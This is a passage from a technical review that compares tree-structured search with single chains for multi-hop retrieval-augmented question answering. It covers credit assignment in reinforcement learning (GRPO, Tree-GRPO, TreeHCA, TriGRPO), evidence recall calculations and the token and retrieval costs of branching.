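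A line can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On the Varn question, the search for Tarnholm's railway also returned the passage about Orrenby, so a line that wrongly named Otto Brill could still have reached 1884 by luck. PathFinder's first filter requires the right answer at every hop, so it would discard that line for never naming Clara Denholt. The 72-billion-parameter model then judges the remaining lines. The program discards any with faulty inferences or unsupported answers and keeps the one with the lowest penalty for redundant and irrelevant steps. Of 8,000 questions, 6,852 had a line that passed.

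Maram and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on these lines, and both answer new questions in a single chain. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an EM of 75.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 32.1 on MuSiQue and 39.7 on HotpotQA. DeepRAG, which also learns from examples written by the larger model, scored 69.4, 32.5 and 39.1 when it retrieved at every step.

The filters account for much of PathFinder's performance. When Maram and colleagues trained without them, on the shortest correct line for each question, EM was 71.4, 28.0 and 39.3. On MuSiQue, the tree's unfiltered lines were therefore worse training material than DeepRAG's examples. They didn't apply the same filters to chains sampled one at a time, so the tree's contribution remains unclear.

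### Comparing attempts at the same question

PathFinder's smaller models learn only from successful attempts. Reinforcement learning also uses failures. A common method for search models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which ReSearch uses to compare groups of five chains. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the mean for a group of attempts at the same question, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The mean estimates how well the model usually does on that question, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict this.

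GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every attempt at it gets the same reward, because each reward then equals the mean. It also gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a good first query in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it.

A tree lets several attempts share their opening steps, which saves tokens and shows where their results began to differ. Suppose a program builds a tree of four attempts at the Varn question, and they first split over who taught her. Two attempts share a branch that identifies Clara Denholt. One then looks up Denholt's birthplace and answers 1884, while the other searches for her herbarium and never finds a year. The other two share a branch that settles on Otto Brill. One answers 1871 and the other gives up. Only 1884 is correct, so the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

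The value of a step is the mean reward of the endings below it. Its credit is that value minus the mean reward of all endings below the fork it branches from.

| Fork | Step | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who taught Varn? (mean 0.25) | Find Denholt | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| | Settle on Brill | 0 | −0.25 |
| After Denholt (mean 0.5) | Look up her birthplace | 1 | +0.5 |
| | Search for her herbarium | 0 | −0.5 |
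| After Brill (mean 0) | Continue to 1871 | 0 | 0 |
| | Give up | 0 | 0 |

If the same four attempts were separate chains, their rewards would have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO would give +1.73 to every step of the successful attempt and −0.58 to every step of the other three, including the step that found Denholt in the second attempt. In the tree, both Denholt attempts share that step, so it receives +1.73 from one and −0.58 from the other, an average of +0.58. The step that settled on Brill receives −0.58 from both of its attempts. Separate chains would produce this contrast only if some happened to start with the same query.

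### Random forks at equal training budgets

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced Tree-GRPO, which builds such trees with random forks. The program first runs M complete chains. In each one, it picks N steps at random and has the model finish the question again from each of them. A new branch starts about halfway through on average, so it takes about half as much computation as a full chain. With M = 2 and N = 2, the program gets six attempts for about the computation of four full chains (2 + 4 × ½). It scores each attempt once against the others in its tree and once against all attempts at the question, then adds the two scores.

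The table gives EM averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle for Qwen2.5-3B after training. The budget is the computation used for training attempts on each question, measured in complete chains.

| Training budget | Separate chains | Tree, two branches per chain | Best tree shape tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
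| 16 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 37.3 |

The tree with a budget of four beat separate chains with a budget of sixteen. With a budget of two, the model trained on chains hardly learned to search repeatedly.

The gap probably narrows because larger groups more often contain both a success and a failure, so the tree's extra attempts add less. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, two separate attempts earn different rewards 32% of the time, while sixteen attempts include at least one success and one failure 97% of the time. The tree's shape also matters. At a budget of eight, two chains with six branches each restored the lead to 5.0 points, the same as at a budget of four. But too few starting chains can hurt, since more of the attempts share an opening. At a budget of sixteen, two chains with eleven branches each scored only 35.3.

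Some of the narrowing may be noise. Bamboogle is a small set but makes up a quarter of the average, and the tree's score on it fell from 43.2 to 36.0 when the budget rose from four to eight. Without Bamboogle, the tree with two branches per chain leads by 15.5, 4.5, 4.2 and 3.2 points at the four budgets.

Both the extra attempts and the finer credit helped. At a budget of four, comparing all the tree's attempts in one group raised the average from 31.8 to 33.8, and adding comparisons within each tree raised it to 36.8. Without Bamboogle, the two gains are 2.6 and 1.8 points. Training collapsed when the program used only the comparisons within trees, which had three attempts each. Branching in the middle of a step instead of between steps lowered the average to 22.2, well below that of separate chains.

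Training on trees also raised the average number of searches per question from 2.4 to 3.0. The model may therefore do better partly because its single chain is longer, since longer chains also helped CoRAG.

### Choosing where to fork

Forking at random can waste branches on lines of reasoning that are already hopeless. Three methods from 2026 use the reference answer or an earlier success to choose where to fork.

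*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IGRPO, a method that branches more often where the right answer has become more likely. After each search, IGRPO scores how probable the reference answer is under the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A line's value v is the average of this score and its increase since the previous step, and IGRPO extends the line with probability proportional to eᵛ. Suppose the score on the Varn question starts at 0.1, rises to 0.5 after the model finds Denholt, and stays at 0.1 after it finds Brill. The values are then 0.45 and 0.05, so IGRPO picks the Denholt line 60% of the time. This preference is mild, but a stronger one did worse on most datasets.

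*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to find mistakes. When a step makes the reference answer less likely, the program goes back to before that step and tries two new ones. It continues from one of them, favoring the one that scores better, and keeps the original line of reasoning for comparison.

One of the paper's training examples asks which team Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Final. Two branches share the searches showing that he won with the Miami Heat in 2012. One branch then gives the San Antonio Spurs as its answer without checking, while the other searches for Miami's opponent and finds the Oklahoma City Thunder. The second branch receives a higher reward, which favors the extra search.

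TreeHCA samples promising steps more often than the model would, so it gives each of those samples less weight when it calculates credit. For example, if the model would take two steps equally often but TreeHCA samples one three times as often as the other, each sample of that step counts a third as much.

TriGRPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reuses queries that have already worked. It keeps a record of successful attempts at each question. When another attempt has sent the same queries so far as a successful one, the program starts a sibling branch with the query that the successful attempt sent next. If one attempt on the Varn question opened with "Ilse Varn learned botany from" and reached 1884, another attempt could get a branch that opens the same way. The model then continues that branch by itself.

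Zhao and colleagues prove that copying a successful step helps on average if the states truly match. If q is the chance of success after each possible step and h is the model's average chance, the expected gain is

Var(q) / h

If the model is equally likely to write a query that succeeds with probability 0.6 and one that succeeds with probability 0.2, the average success rate h is 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. Copying the query from a successful attempt raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. The gain is zero when every query is equally likely to succeed. TriGRPO also compares each attempt with past results on the same question and on similar ones, so the model can still learn when all current attempts fail.

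The next table compares each model trained with trees to the best model trained on separate chains in the same paper. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole attempts instead of individual tokens, while GiGPO and StepSearch assign credit to individual steps. All scores are average EM on the four multi-hop datasets, some calculated from the scores for each dataset. They are comparable only within a row, because training differs between rows and TreeHCA's averages give larger datasets more weight.

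| Method | Model | Best training on chains | Training on trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.7 (GSPO) | 19.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 33.5 (GSPO) | 36.8 |
| Tree-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4 (GRPO) | 37.8 |
| Tree-GRPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 44.2 (GSPO) | 45.3 |
| IGRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 (StepSearch) | 31.3 |
| IGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6 (GiGPO) | 38.2 |
| TreeHCA | Qwen3-4B | 46.0 (GRPO) | 48.5 |
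| TreeHCA | Qwen3-8B | 48.6 (GSPO) | 50.3 |
| TriGRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.1 (GiGPO) | 26.6 |
| TriGRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 37.6 (GiGPO) | 38.3 |

Trees lead in every row, but by only 0.7 to 3.3 points for models with at least three billion parameters. Tree-GRPO had a much larger lead of 10 points with Llama-3.2-3B. The smaller leads are not much larger than the variation between training runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained TreeHCA three times, its average had a standard deviation of 0.8 points with the smaller model and 1.3 with the larger.

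A chain method can make up much of the difference with a slightly larger training budget. IGRPO's training steps took 20% longer than those of IGPO, a chain method that rewards each reasoning step for making the reference answer more likely. When Zhang and colleagues gave IGPO six attempts per question instead of five, its multi-hop average rose from 28.1 to 30.4, less than a point behind IGRPO's 31.3.

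TriGRPO's lead is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say they retrained every baseline, yet their scores for GRPO, GSPO and Tree-GRPO almost exactly match those published with Tree-GRPO. If they copied those scores, the methods may have had different set-ups. On the other hand, TriGRPO's lead over GiGPO with the larger model is small because GiGPO scored unusually high on Bamboogle, at 64.1. Without that dataset, TriGRPO leads every chain method by at least 5.9 points.

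Where the tree forks seems to matter at least as much as having a tree. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran Tree-GRPO with the three-billion-parameter model on a mixture of single-hop and multi-hop training questions, its multi-hop average was 25.7, barely above Search-R1's 25.3 and below GiGPO's 28.8. Mukherjee and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain from random forks on HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B. EM was 47.5 with separate chains, 49.0 with random forks and 51.8 with forks placed where a step had made the answer less likely. They ran this test only once, and the separate chains also used a different rule for assigning credit.

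### A tree over the trained model

Apart from MZQA's own tree search, all these scores come from models answering in a single chain. They are evidence that branching helps a model learn, but they don't show whether it helps when the model answers a question. None of the six papers, two on copying a tree's paths and four on reinforcement learning, reports running tree search with the trained model.

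In CoRAG, the nearest comparison, tree search added 0.8 to 1.4 points to a model trained on separately sampled chains. A model trained on trees might gain less, since it may already write the queries that tree search would have found, or it might gain more if the alternative queries it proposes are better. Tree search would be harder on new questions, though, because they have no reference answers, which PathFinder, IGRPO, TreeHCA and TriGRPO all use to decide which branches to keep or extend.

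Tree search might still correct some of the trained model's errors. In two failed examples from Tree-GRPO, the trained model settled early on one of several candidates that only partly fit the question, and it didn't reconsider after seeing later evidence.

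## Does branching find evidence that a chain would miss?

A tree can beat a chain by retrieving a supporting passage that the chain misses, or by making better use of passages that both retrieve. Measuring evidence recall would distinguish these cases, but most papers on trees report only answer scores.

### A calculation with three hops

The earlier example with two candidates per hop can be extended to count queries, again with invented numbers. A question has h hops, and one query finds the supporting passage for a hop with probability p, independently of every other query. A single chain that sends one query per hop finds the complete evidence with probability p^h. If a tree sends k differently worded queries at each hop and always recognizes a successful one, it finds everything with probability

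(1 − (1 − p)^k)^h

With p = 0.7, h = 3 and k = 3, the chain succeeds with probability 0.34 and the tree with probability 0.92. But the tree sends nine queries and the chain sends three. Three independent chains also send nine, and the probability that at least one of them finds all the evidence is 1 − (1 − 0.7³)³, or 0.72.

The tree beats the separate chains because it can combine steps that succeeded in different chains. One chain might find the right teacher but follow up with a badly worded birthplace query, while another has a well-worded birthplace query but the wrong teacher. Neither chain reaches the answer, but a tree could use both good queries on the same path.

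A single chain can do this too if it retries. If the model recognizes a failed query as reliably as the tree does and rewords it up to twice before giving up, it also finds everything with probability 0.92. It needs only about four queries on average, because it stops rewording as soon as one works. Under these assumptions, trying alternatives in parallel finds no more than trying them one at a time. The tree has an advantage when a failure is hard to recognize at the time, as it was with Otto Brill, because it keeps another branch open until later evidence reveals the mistake.

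### Passages that no wording reaches

The assumption of independence overstates the benefit of extra queries for every method that sends them. A passage may refer to its subject only by a nickname, or dozens of similar passages may outrank it however the model words the query. The collection may also lack the passage, as the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot did for more than a third of the training questions that Zhao and colleagues drew.

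Suppose 20% of supporting passages are unreachable however the query is worded. To keep the average success rate at 0.7, each query for one of the other passages must succeed with probability 0.875, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. All three passages are reachable with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, so no method can have a higher probability of finding all three. The table gives the probability of finding all three.

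| Method | Queries | Every passage reachable | 20% unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three independent chains | 9 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Tree with three wordings per hop | 9 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The tree's lead over three chains shrinks from 20 points to less than two. When a passage is unreachable, every wording the tree tries fails, and so do all three chains, so retrying helps neither method. When all three passages are reachable, each is easy to find. One chain then succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 96% of the time, so the tree has few partial successes to combine.

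How far the tree's lead shrinks depends on how hard the reachable passages are to find. If each query for a reachable passage succeeded with probability 0.7 instead of 0.875, the tree would find everything with probability 0.47 and the three chains with probability 0.37. Branching at every hop should therefore help most when passages are moderately hard to find, and add little when they are easy or impossible to find.

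### Which branches retrieve anything new

A branch can add evidence only if it leads to a passage that the other branches haven't retrieved. Rewording a query can do this, and so can splitting the question differently, if the new sub-questions produce new queries. Sampling several answers from the same passages may correct a misreading, but it can't find a missing passage because it sends no new query.

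*SPARC-RAG* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewording queries. In each round of the system, a model writes one or more queries, and each query starts a branch that retrieves six passages, takes notes and proposes an answer. The model picks the best branch, adds useful notes from the others, and either stops or starts another round. With Qwen2.5-7B, recall on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue rose steadily as the number of branches went from one to two to four. Extra rounds stopped improving F1 after about the fourth, but extra branches still helped. This is good evidence that rewording finds more passages, but not that branching finds more than a chain with the same number of queries, because four branches send four times as many queries per round as one.

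One of the paper's examples asks where the parent company of Anticimex has its headquarters. With one branch, the system never retrieved the passage about the parent company, EQT, but with two, one query identified EQT and the other found its headquarters. A chain could have sent those two queries one after the other. The second query depends on knowing the name EQT. Branches in the same round don't have access to each other's results, so the model must have taken the name from an earlier round or from memory.

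Rewordings add little if they return mostly the same passages. Yang and colleagues measure this with Jaccard overlap, the number of passages both queries return divided by the number of different passages the two return together. If two queries return six passages each and share four, the overlap is 4/8, and the second query has added only two passages. They trained the model to prefer sets of queries that together retrieved more of the supporting passages, which also reduced the overlap. On questions that went to a second round, recall rose from 70.6% to 77.3% on HotpotQA, from 77.6% to 84.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 58.8% to 61.1% on MuSiQue. The gain was smallest on MuSiQue, where recall was lowest, perhaps because more of its passages are hard to reach with any wording. Since the system used two branches before and after training, the gains came from better queries rather than more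 of them. AirRAG's best setting also sampled extra outputs only for the question analysis and the rewordings.

Two baselines in the same paper show the difference between rereading and searching again. In the first, the system searches once, samples between two and ten answers from those passages, and takes a majority vote. The second is Iter-RetGen, a chain that uses each draft answer to write the next query. The table gives F1 scores with Qwen2.5-7B.

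| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 42.5 | 38.5 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| One search, vote among several answers | 42.4 | 38.2 | 13.8 | 24.0 |
| Iter-RetGen | 50.2 | 37.9 | 21.4 | 36.6 |

Voting made no real difference on the three larger sets, even though the scores use the number of samples that worked best. Its six-point gain on the much smaller Bamboogle could be due to chance. Searching again helped on every set except 2WikiMultihopQA.

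The branching versions of SupportChain, which drew their candidate answers from shared search results, brought no gain either. When Gu tested the version with a trained scorer on a separate set of development questions, it scored 3.8 F1 points lower than the single chain.

Splitting a question into sub-questions clearly brings in new passages. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that answers sub-questions in order and keeps the ten best passages found so far. Averaged over MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, its recall was 41 points higher after the last hop than after the first. But the later sub-questions are the remaining hops of one plan, and a chain would ask them too, so the gain doesn't measure what a second, competing plan would have found.

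### Searching over ways to split the question

A competing plan might get around an unreachable passage by relying on different facts. Shi and colleagues give an example in which their system, RT-RAG, had to name the son of the Italian navigator who, sailing for England, explored the eastern coast of the continent where Ulises Solís was born. The first plan was to find Solís's birthplace and then its continent, but the collection didn't include his birthplace. RT-RAG dropped that step and asked for the continent directly. It got North America, which led to John Cabot and then to his son Sebastian. No rewording of the birthplace query could have worked, but the birthplace wasn't needed to answer the question. If plans can often be changed in this way, the calculation's limit of 0.51 is too low. But RT-RAG changed its plan after a failed search, with no rival plan running, so a chain could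 have done the same.

RT-RAG also compares plans before it searches. The model first identifies the kind of answer needed, the names already in the question and the unknowns it has to find. For the Varn question, the answer would be a year, the known name would be Ilse Varn, and the unknowns would be her teacher and the teacher's birthplace. The program then chooses among the five candidate decompositions by tree shape alone. A tree with the sub-question "Who taught Ilse Varn?" has the same shape as one with "From whom did Ilse Varn learn botany?", although only the second wording retrieves Clara Denholt. The program never runs queries from the rejected trees, so they can't contribute passages.

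In an ablation with Qwen2.5-14B, Shi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the change in F1.

| Part removed | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among five decompositions | −0.8 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Rewording queries after a poor result | −3.0 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Voting among several answers to a sub-question | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Analysing the question before splitting it | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.7 |

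Every part seems to help a little, but each dataset has only 200 questions and no removal changed the number of exact matches by more than six, so the ablation can't establish which part matters most. Letting the system split questions more deeply made a larger difference. Raising the tree's maximum depth from one to two improved F1 by 8.9 points on MuSiQue, 15.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.7 on HotpotQA, while raising it from two to four added at most another 2.4. Splitting the question therefore mattered much more than choosing among several ways to split it. Shi and colleagues report answer scores but not evidence recall, so these gains could come from better passages or from better use of them.

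Liu, Hardy and colleagues, in *RAG-DOLL*, search over plans and documents together. They argue that a tree which only varies its sub-queries is still committed to one plan, and that a bad plan can spoil every branch. Each node in their Monte Carlo tree search holds the plan, the current step, the documents kept so far and the document under consideration. The model has four actions:

- Next step keeps the current document and searches for the next step of the plan.
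- Next document replaces the current document with the one ranked just below it.
- Modify plan rewrites the remaining steps, using what the model has read so far, and searches again.
- Answer ends the search.

The first three can all bring in new text. On the Varn question, the passage about Clara Denholt ranked third for the original query, just below the cut-off, so choosing "next document" twice would have reached it without rewording the query. A chain could get the same benefit from a larger k.

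With GPT-4o-mini and about 5.2 million Wikipedia documents, RAG-DOLL reached an EM of 48.8 on HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues then tried the same four actions without the tree. EM was 28.0 when the program picked actions at random in proportion to the model's ratings, 24.2 when it picked them completely at random, and 4.2 when it always took the top-rated action. A score that low suggests a faulty baseline more than a weakness of chains. The model may have kept recommending another search until the program stopped at its limit of six actions, and the program counts a missing answer as wrong.

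IRCoT, a working chain, scored 42.3 in their comparison using the same model. The tree scored 6.5 points higher, but on samples of 130 questions a single score has a standard error of about four points. RAG-DOLL and the MZQA clone, which answers in a single chain, both have an F1 of 59.6, although they use different models. Liu and colleagues don't report evidence recall either.

### How much evidence a chain leaves behind

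Wang and colleagues measured recall for CoRAG's chain but not for its tree search. They merged the results of all the chain's queries into one ranked list with reciprocal rank fusion, which favors passages that rank high in one or more of the separate lists. They then checked whether the answer text appeared in the top 10 or top 100 passages. This is the looser form of evidence recall, which also counts passages that contain the right words by coincidence.

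| Dataset | One search, top 10 | Chain, top 10 | One search, top 100 | Chain, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.1 | 72.1 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.9 | 81.4 | 74.6 | 88.8 |
| Bamboogle | 31.2 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| MuSiQue | 29.0 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 68.4 |

The chain found far more evidence than a single search, which supports searching hop by hop, with or without branches. On MuSiQue, the top 100 results from one search still contained the answer more often than the chain's top 10, so some of the missing evidence was in the single search's ranking but too low for the model to receive it.

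For 32% of MuSiQue questions, the answer was missing even from the chain's top 100 passages, which leaves considerable room for a better search of CoRAG's 36 million passages. Some of those answers may be unreachable, and for others the chain may have followed the wrong person or place. CoRAG's tree search raised exact match on MuSiQue by only 1.3 points over the greedy chain, so it either found little of the missing evidence or used it poorly.

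In a smaller collection, a chain may miss much less evidence. Gu ran SupportChain on 500 MuSiQue development questions and traced each failure to the first hop that went wrong. In 5.2% of the questions, the search results for that hop lacked the supporting passage. In 33.2%, SupportChain retrieved the passage but did not answer the hop correctly. On another 500 questions, the figures were 6.8% and 28.4%. Better retrieval at the failed hop could therefore have helped with only about 5% to 7% of the questions.

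Gu sorted the 166 questions in the 33.2% by what had gone wrong:

| Problem | Questions |
|---|---|
| Another answer taken from the right passage | 65 |
| Answer taken from a different passage | 48 |
| Plan with a different number of hops from the reference | 32 |
| No answer given | 14 |
| Right passage used only at another hop | 7 |

Most of the 65 answers in the first row differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail. A new decomposition might help with some of the 32 faulty plans, but most of the other cases need more careful reading. These results come from a strong embedding retriever and pools of roughly 10,000 passages. Unhelpful search results caused a much larger share of the errors in *Knowing When to Ask*, which used BM25 and a weaker model, so how much rewording a query can help depends heavily on the retriever.

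Repeated runs don't necessarily widen the search. SupportChain's single chain gave the final reader 81.6% of the supporting passages on the MuSiQue test questions. Two more runs, with planning examples chosen to resemble each question, gave it 82.2% and 81.8%. These averages don't show whether the runs found the same passages, but the two extra runs agreed on the answer to 88.8% of the questions, which suggests that their passages overlapped a good deal.

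### A better retriever instead of more branches

If a chain misses passages because its retriever ranks them too low, improving the retriever is an alternative to branching. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small embedding retriever that runs a chain without a language model. At each step, it turns the question and all the passages found so far into one list of numbers, then adds the closest new passage to those already found. On the Varn question, if the retriever found Otto Brill's passage first, every later query would include it, which would probably pull the search towards Tarnholm.

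Developers usually train such retrievers only on histories of correct passages, so the retrievers never learn what to do after a mistake. But mistakes are common on long questions. When a retriever trained this way was run on four-hop MuSiQue questions, 70% of the histories with evidence still to find contained a wrong passage at the third step, and 89% did at the fourth.

Qiu and colleagues measured the harm from these passages by deleting them from 1,358 histories and rerunning the same retriever. It selected a missing supporting passage 32.1% of the time, up from 20.8% before the deletion. The deletion removed only part of the retriever's difficulty, probably because these questions are harder to begin with.

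Their remedy is to train the retriever on the histories it produces itself:

1. The current retriever runs a chain on every training question, and the program saves each history, including any wrong passages.
2. The program labels each history with the earliest supporting passage still missing. It doesn't penalize the retriever for choosing another missing supporting passage instead.
3. The retriever trains on an equal mix of these histories and correct ones.
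4. The program collects new histories at the start of each pass through the training data, since an improved retriever makes different mistakes.

This mainly improved recovery from wrong passages. On a fixed set of histories, the chance of choosing a missing supporting passage next rose only from 67.0% to 69.0% when the history contained no wrong passages, but from 25.0% to 35.8% after one and from 14.5% to 29.2% after two or more. A chain can therefore learn some of the recovery that a tree is supposed to provide, without keeping alternatives open.

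Qiu and colleagues' new retriever placed every supporting passage in its top ten for 59.8% of MuSiQue questions, against 49.5% for Search-R1 using the untrained version of the same embedding model. For the top five, the figures were 49.3% and 36.5%, but that comparison is unfair to Search-R1 because it adds three passages per search, so its first five cover less than two full searches. The new retriever also had the advantage of training on MuSiQue questions with known supporting passages.

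Results were mixed on two harder sets, which Qiu and colleagues built by extending HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA to longer chains. Neither system had trained on these sets directly. On the extended HotpotQA, their retriever found all the evidence in its top ten results for 29.6% of questions, compared with 25.7% for Search-R1. On the extended 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1 did better, with 37.0% compared with 32.8%.

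Better retrieval led to better answers. When one model read the top five passages from each retriever on MuSiQue, its EM was 38.6 with the conventionally trained retriever and 44.1 with the retriever trained on its own mistakes. Four-hop questions remained very difficult, though. Every retriever in the comparison placed all four supporting passages in its top five for less than 7% of them.

### Recall at an equal number of queries

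No published study appears to compare the evidence recall of a tree and a single chain when both send the same number of queries to the same corpus. The closest experiments each differ from that setup in some important way.

*CHART* (2026) compares two versions of one model, trained on the same data and each allowed about 25 searches, but it measures accuracy instead of recall. The first version sent one query at a time, while the second sent about four at once before reading the results. The second was 4.0 points more accurate, a difference of six questions out of 150. This favors sending several queries at once, but neither version was a tree, and a chain can also send several queries in one step, as GPT-5.4 does in CORE.

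*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) measures recall, but on the different task of matching pieces of evidence to entries in a classification. One round of parallel queries found the right entry in the top 50 in 55.0% of cases. A loop that began with the same round and then revised its queries for up to three more rounds reached 54.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Further revision may add little after a varied first round. This result may not carry over to multi-hop questions, where the first round often can't include the best query because the bridge entity's name hasn't been found yet.

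Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing this, by trying beam search on their retriever. Beam search keeps several partial chains at each step, here the two or four whose passages have the highest total similarity scores. The table shows the share of MuSiQue questions for which the top five passages include every supporting passage, based on one training run of each kind.

| Partial chains kept | Queries per question | Usual training | Trained on own mistakes |
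|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy chain) | 4 | 44.6% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 13 | 46.3% | 50.7% |

With the usual training, keeping two chains instead of one added 1.8 points but took nearly twice as many queries, and keeping four added nothing more. On the longer HotpotQA questions, two chains added 3.0 points to the top-ten figure and four added 1.6.

These small gains may understate what a tree could find. The branches never reword a query, and no language model judges them. The final ranking also puts the winning chain's passages first, so a supporting passage found by a losing chain may fall outside the top five and not count toward the score. Even so, the greedy chain trained on its own mistakes found complete evidence more often with four queries than the ordinary retriever did with thirteen, and branching then added only 0.2 points.

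## What branching costs, and how it fares at an equal budget

Besides the retrieval itself, each query in a tree search requires the model to write the query, read the passages that come back and, in most trees, score the result. Researchers measure this work in model calls, input tokens, output tokens, retrieval calls, evaluator calls or elapsed time, and which method looks more efficient can depend on the measure they choose.

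### Counting the cost of one question

The Varn question shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose the instructions and the question take 500 tokens, each retrieval adds 700 tokens to a line of reasoning, and each model call writes 50 tokens. In the tree, an evaluator reads the whole line after each retrieval. The other numbers follow from the three runs described at the start, in which the tree tried three first queries and then continued two lines.

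| | One chain | Three chains | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval calls | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Calls that write a query or an answer | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Evaluator calls | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Output tokens | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Input tokens | 6,200 | 18,600 | 25,500 |
| Input tokens with prefix caching | 2,600 | 6,800 | 5,400 |
| Model calls that must wait for one another | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The tree makes fewer retrievals than the three chains but uses more input and output tokens, because the evaluator rereads each line of reasoning as it grows. Even with the single chain, the model reads 6,200 tokens to process 2,600 tokens of text, because it rereads the text from the beginning at every call.

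Prefix caching removes most of this rereading. The server stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Separate chains share only the instructions and the question, whereas branches of a tree share everything up to the point where they split. Caching therefore helps the tree more, and in this example the tree's input takes less computation than that of the three chains. Caching doesn't reduce the number of calls, the output tokens or the retrievals. An evaluator whose prompt opens with its own instructions also can't reuse what the server computed for the query writer, because the prompts must match from the first token.

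Parallel execution reduces only the waiting time. In this example, the three chains need four successive calls and the tree needs seven, because the tree search must wait for the evaluator at each hop.

The comparison also depends on the price of a search. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assumes a paid search service that charges half a cent per query. Twenty searches then cost ten cents, while the tokens for the same question cost less than half a cent. At those prices, a tree that saves searches is cheap even if it uses many more tokens. But researchers who host a fixed corpus themselves, as Li, Deng and colleagues did with a copy of Wikipedia, pay no such fee, so tokens make up a much larger share of their cost.

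### What published trees spend

RAG-Star allows up to 50 simulations per question, each of which adds three sub-queries. The tree can therefore grow to 150 nodes, and each node needs a retrieval and an evaluation as well as the model's own work. A six-step chain makes about six retrievals, 1/25 as many as the full tree. The program could process the three sub-queries in a simulation in parallel, but it has to run the simulations one after another. The limit of 50 may be higher than necessary, since accuracy on StrategyQA levelled off as Jiang and colleagues raised the limit.

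AirRAG adds less overhead. On HotpotQA, Feng and colleagues measured 3.8 seconds for retrieving once and answering, 6.7 seconds for an iterative chain and 12.8 seconds for the tree, which is nearly twice as long as the chain. The tree's token use could have grown by a larger factor if some of its branches ran in parallel.

Co-E, the system with linked text and graph notes, allows a more direct comparison because it can run as either a chain or a tree. Man and Nguyen measured its average use per question on Bamboogle.

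| | IRCoT | Co-E as a chain | Co-E as a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 32.2 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Model calls | 9.3 | 58.0 | 204.1 |
| Output tokens | 1,200 | 7,800 | 27,000 |

The tree used about 3.5 times as many calls and output tokens as the chain, and answered four or five more of the 125 questions correctly. The verifier, which judges the branches, produced only about 4% of the tree's output, with about 15 calls per question and 80 tokens per call. Most of the extra output came from running the other parts of the system more often. For example, the tree used 44 calls to extract facts from documents, compared with 19 for the chain, and 33 calls to write answers, compared with 9.

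These totals include calls that the program answered from stored results. They leave out input tokens and the hidden reasoning that Qwen3 writes before each reply, which Man and Nguyen had switched on. The full token count for both modes is therefore higher.

Man and Nguyen also did not give the chain a budget equal to the tree's. Three separate Co-E chains would use 174 calls and 23,400 output tokens, less than one tree uses, and a vote among them might recover some of the tree's 3.6-point lead. In CoRAG, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points, so a method with 3.5 times the tokens could score higher even if branching itself contributed nothing. However, the gain from lengthening Co-E's single chain levelled off, so extra depth alone might not have closed the gap. The tree's lead grew to 5.1 points when Man and Nguyen switched to a model with half as many parameters.

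Bagan's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Optimizing Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Reinforcement Learning-Based Methods*, compares Monte Carlo tree search with iterative retrieval. Tree search reached 11.2% accuracy and iterative retrieval 8.8%, a gap that would be three questions on a set the size of Bamboogle. The methods also differ in more than branching, since the tree search can use one model to write sub-queries and another to answer them. Some of the rewards Bagan describes, such as exact match, require the reference answer, so they wouldn't be available for new questions.

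The thesis is more useful on how wide a tree should be. In small trials with one to five branches per node, the model began to write identical sub-queries when asked for four or more, and even a third was often unnecessary. Bagan settled on two. The program removes duplicates before retrieving documents for them, but only after making the calls that wrote them.

### A tree that watches its budget

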